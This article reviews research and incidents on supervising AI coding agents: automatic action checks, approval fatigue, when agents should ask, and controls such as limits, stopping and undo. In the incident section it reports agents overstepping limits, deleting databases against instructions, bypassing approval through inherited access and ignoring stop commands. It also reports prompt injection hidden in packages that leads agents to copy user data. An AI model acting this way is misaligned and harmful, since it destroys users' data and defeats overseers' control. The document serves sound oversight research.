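A good check must also let safe commands through, since one that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. This check caught 89%, but the announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands it blocked in this experiment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product.

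Records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a model graded the harm, and because users chose which mode to work in, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

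### Automatic review with a person as backup

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

The check reviews each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The check blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval.

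This kind of deferral hands people the sessions with many blocks, which are probably the riskiest, even though people did far worse than the check in Anthropic's own experiment. People may read a prompt more carefully when prompts are rare and come after a series of blocks. But they haven't followed the earlier steps, and they must then approve every further action, so fatigue could return. The experiment didn't test this arrangement.

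The automatic mode's check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so users have to run such a command themselves or leave that mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that approval fatigue is real and that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

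Willison worries less about accidents than about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. A software package might, for example, tell the agent to download model files with a tool that secretly copies the user's data. The command would look routine to a person and perhaps to an automatic check. He therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on anyone recognizing a bad command.

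### How experienced users supervise an agent

Many users had already moved away from approving every action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

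Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

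Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product. Not all interruptions are corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32% of them, but in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also can't show whether users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

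The agent's questions are another form of oversight. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping itself was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to ask for approval.

This suggests that the agent can sometimes recognize when it is unsure. However, Anthropic notes that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and nobody measured how often it should have asked but didn't. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

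The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who returns to an agent after 45 minutes has far more to catch up on than a driver who looks up from a phone.

Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether they can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Its experiment with the testers supports the first point. Effective oversight is harder to establish, because a user who is rarely needed has little reason to keep watching.

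### When should an agent ask a question?

Questions take up the user's attention, and a person who runs several agents may receive many at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records for the answer, do other parts of its task, or ask the person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

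Suppose an agent is buying equipment for a manager and doesn't know the longest delivery time she will accept. Each period of delay costs 1, sending her a question costs 1, and her time to answer costs 1. Searching earlier orders costs 0.1 and has a 50% chance of finding the answer, and a second search would not help. The manager is free in half of the periods, so the agent waits two periods on average for her to answer a question.

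If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first costs 1.1, which covers the search and the period it takes. Half the time the search fails and the agent has to ask anyway, which costs 1 for the question, 1 for the answer and 2 for the wait. The expected total cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

Asking first costs 1 for the question and 1 for the first period. Half the time the manager answers at once, which adds 1. Otherwise, the agent searches during that period, which adds 0.1, and if the search fails, as it does half the time, the wait and the answer add 3. The expected total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.3, so the agent should search first.

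If the agent also has one period of other work to do, such as adding up each supplier's costs, the same method gives the second row of the table.

| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has other work, it should ask first, because it can do that work while it waits. This makes the manager more likely to have to answer (75%, compared with 50%) but lowers the total cost. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

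An agent that has asked should also keep searching if

chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 and the right side is 0.1. If the search succeeds before the manager replies, the agent can withdraw its question. When a search can miss an answer that is in the records, each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records hold the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the chance of success is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second and 14% on the third if the earlier ones fail.

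When several agents have questions for one person, the best order for answering them depends on the whole set of questions. Suppose agent A's question is urgent but the answer is probably in the records, while the answer to agent B's question probably isn't. If only A and B are waiting, the person may do best to answer A first. If agent C joins with a question that only the person can answer, it can be better to start with B, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

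Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of agents delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most important task. Its advantage was largest when the person was rarely available. In a test with real language models where searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11% over a policy that ignored the other agents when the person was rarely available, but nothing when the person was always available.

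In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct, the system knows the probabilities, and an agent never goes ahead on a guess. Real agents can guess, and a wrong guess may be worse for the user than a question. The model is therefore a better guide to when an agent should ask than to whether it should be allowed to guess.

### When should a person take back control?

When to step in also depends on what the agent has done recently. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent tried to read a file at the wrong location. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step. One mistake can lead to others because the agent keeps working from false information.

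Yan and colleagues therefore model errors that cluster, with each error raising the rate of further errors by an amount that fades over time. The supervisor can let the agent work alone or direct the work. Directing the work weakens the effect of past errors but carries a higher penalty in the model, which also adds a penalty for every handoff.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour. Each error adds 0.4 to that rate, and the addition halves every hour. If the agent made one error an hour ago and another just now, its current rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 an hour. Suppose an error costs $100 to fix. Supervision by a person costs $30 an hour and, while it lasts, cancels the extra risk from past errors.

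The extra risk is now 0.6 × $100 = $60 an hour, which is more than the $30 an hour that supervision costs. After one hour without errors, the extra risk has fallen to $30 an hour, and the person should hand control back. Over that hour, supervision prevents about $43 of expected damage and costs $30, so taking over is worthwhile only if the two handoffs together cost less than about $13. The true benefit is somewhat larger, since each error that the person prevents would have made others more likely.

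A project's current quality isn't enough for a supervisor to decide whether to step in. Two projects can be in the same condition, but if the agent on one of them has made no recent errors, the supervisor should leave that agent alone.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues found that models predicted later errors better when they took account of earlier ones, both in coding sessions and in a separate set of multi-step tasks. The analysis was exploratory, and the test on coding sessions included only 52 errors. The evidence that supervision helps comes entirely from simulation. In the simulations, the best policy gave the person control about 46% of the time in the standard case, 1% when the clustering was half as strong and 74% when it was one and a half times as strong.

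The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of errors promptly. If an error goes unnoticed, a dangerous period looks like a quiet one, and the rule would favor leaving the agent in control. It also does not cover emergencies, for which Yan and colleagues say an immediate override may be necessary.

### Controls between delegation and shutdown

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents with AI systems into 12 kinds of failure in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They found that interfaces let users hand over authority but give them few ways to limit it. Users need to be able to set limits in advance, stop the agent cleanly and undo what it has done.

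Limits often failed because users could express them only as instructions, which an agent weighs along with many other things. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, and it deleted his production database anyway. A real limit works regardless of what the agent concludes. For example, the founder could have given the agent an account without permission to delete data.

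Permissions can be too broad. A coding agent in the program Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token that the company had issued for managing internet domains. An approval step also doesn't protect anyone if the agent can act with the approver's authority. At Amazon, changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but an agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the requirement and caused an outage of about 13 hours.

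Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. When an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw began deleting a Meta employee's email, she repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program there, more than 200 emails were gone. In 60 of the 695 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was leading the task in 54 of these.

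Even when a stop button works, the user may press it while the agent is partway through an action. Feng and colleagues ask whether the agent should halt immediately or finish its current step first, and how it can safely undo what it has just done. For example, stopping halfway through moving a set of files could leave them split between two places.

A way to undo an action has to be in place before the agent acts. Google's Antigravity agent erased a section of a user's hard drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, so little could be recovered. Another agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list while testing the booking system and couldn't restore their place. A designer could have the agent move files to a holding folder before deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for a minute. Such delays work only for actions the system can postpone.

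These incidents come from news reports and public databases, which probably overrepresent dramatic failures. They can show which controls were missing but not how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues also found all 12 kinds of failure both when people took part in every step and when the agent led, so giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of the failures but doesn't remove them.

### What users want

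People want different amounts of control for different tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

People trusted the agent least (3.10) and most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65) when the task was to email a professor. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but didn't cause the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people become cautious when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. Only the email task was clearly both, so something else about it could also explain the result.

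Students also complained when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. An error rate would not capture it, because the agent's mistake was making a decision that the user would have wanted to make. The students used a test account with invented documents, and might have minded more if the agent had been using their own email.

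Some users want to work alongside the agent. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) first gave ten professional designers an agent that worked visibly on their shared canvas. The designers wanted to join in when they saw its progress, but they held back because it sometimes misread or reversed their changes. The researchers then built an agent that distinguished the user's edits from its own and updated its plan to fit the user's.

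Twelve designers used the new agent over 255 turns. They stopped it in 7% of turns, gave it new instructions in 27%, and worked at the same time as the agent in 34%. Some edited an element to demonstrate what they wanted, some completed a later step themselves, and others copied an unfinished design to develop separately. They stepped in to fix poor work or a misunderstanding, but also because they had a new idea or wanted to see part of the result early.

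An interface with only a stop button would have supported few of these actions. An agent that lets users join in has to work out whether an edit is a correction, a step it no longer needs to do, or separate work that it should leave alone. The study covered one design program and a small group of professionals, and users may have fewer chances to join in when they can't follow the work on a screen.

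### Choosing which actions need approval

An agent can reduce approval fatigue by asking only about actions that users can't undo. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would show about two prompts instead of 250. The estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action, and a system that used the same judgment to choose its prompts would miss some irreversible actions.

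Showing fewer prompts probably wouldn't be enough, because the testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions. The prompts also have to give people information they can judge. Before sending an email, an agent can display the recipient and the full text. Before deleting data, it could state how many customer records will be deleted and whether a backup exists, which most people would understand more quickly than the command itself.

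That description would need to come from a trial run or a separate check, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe its action wrongly. None of these studies compared prompts that show a command with prompts that show its consequences.
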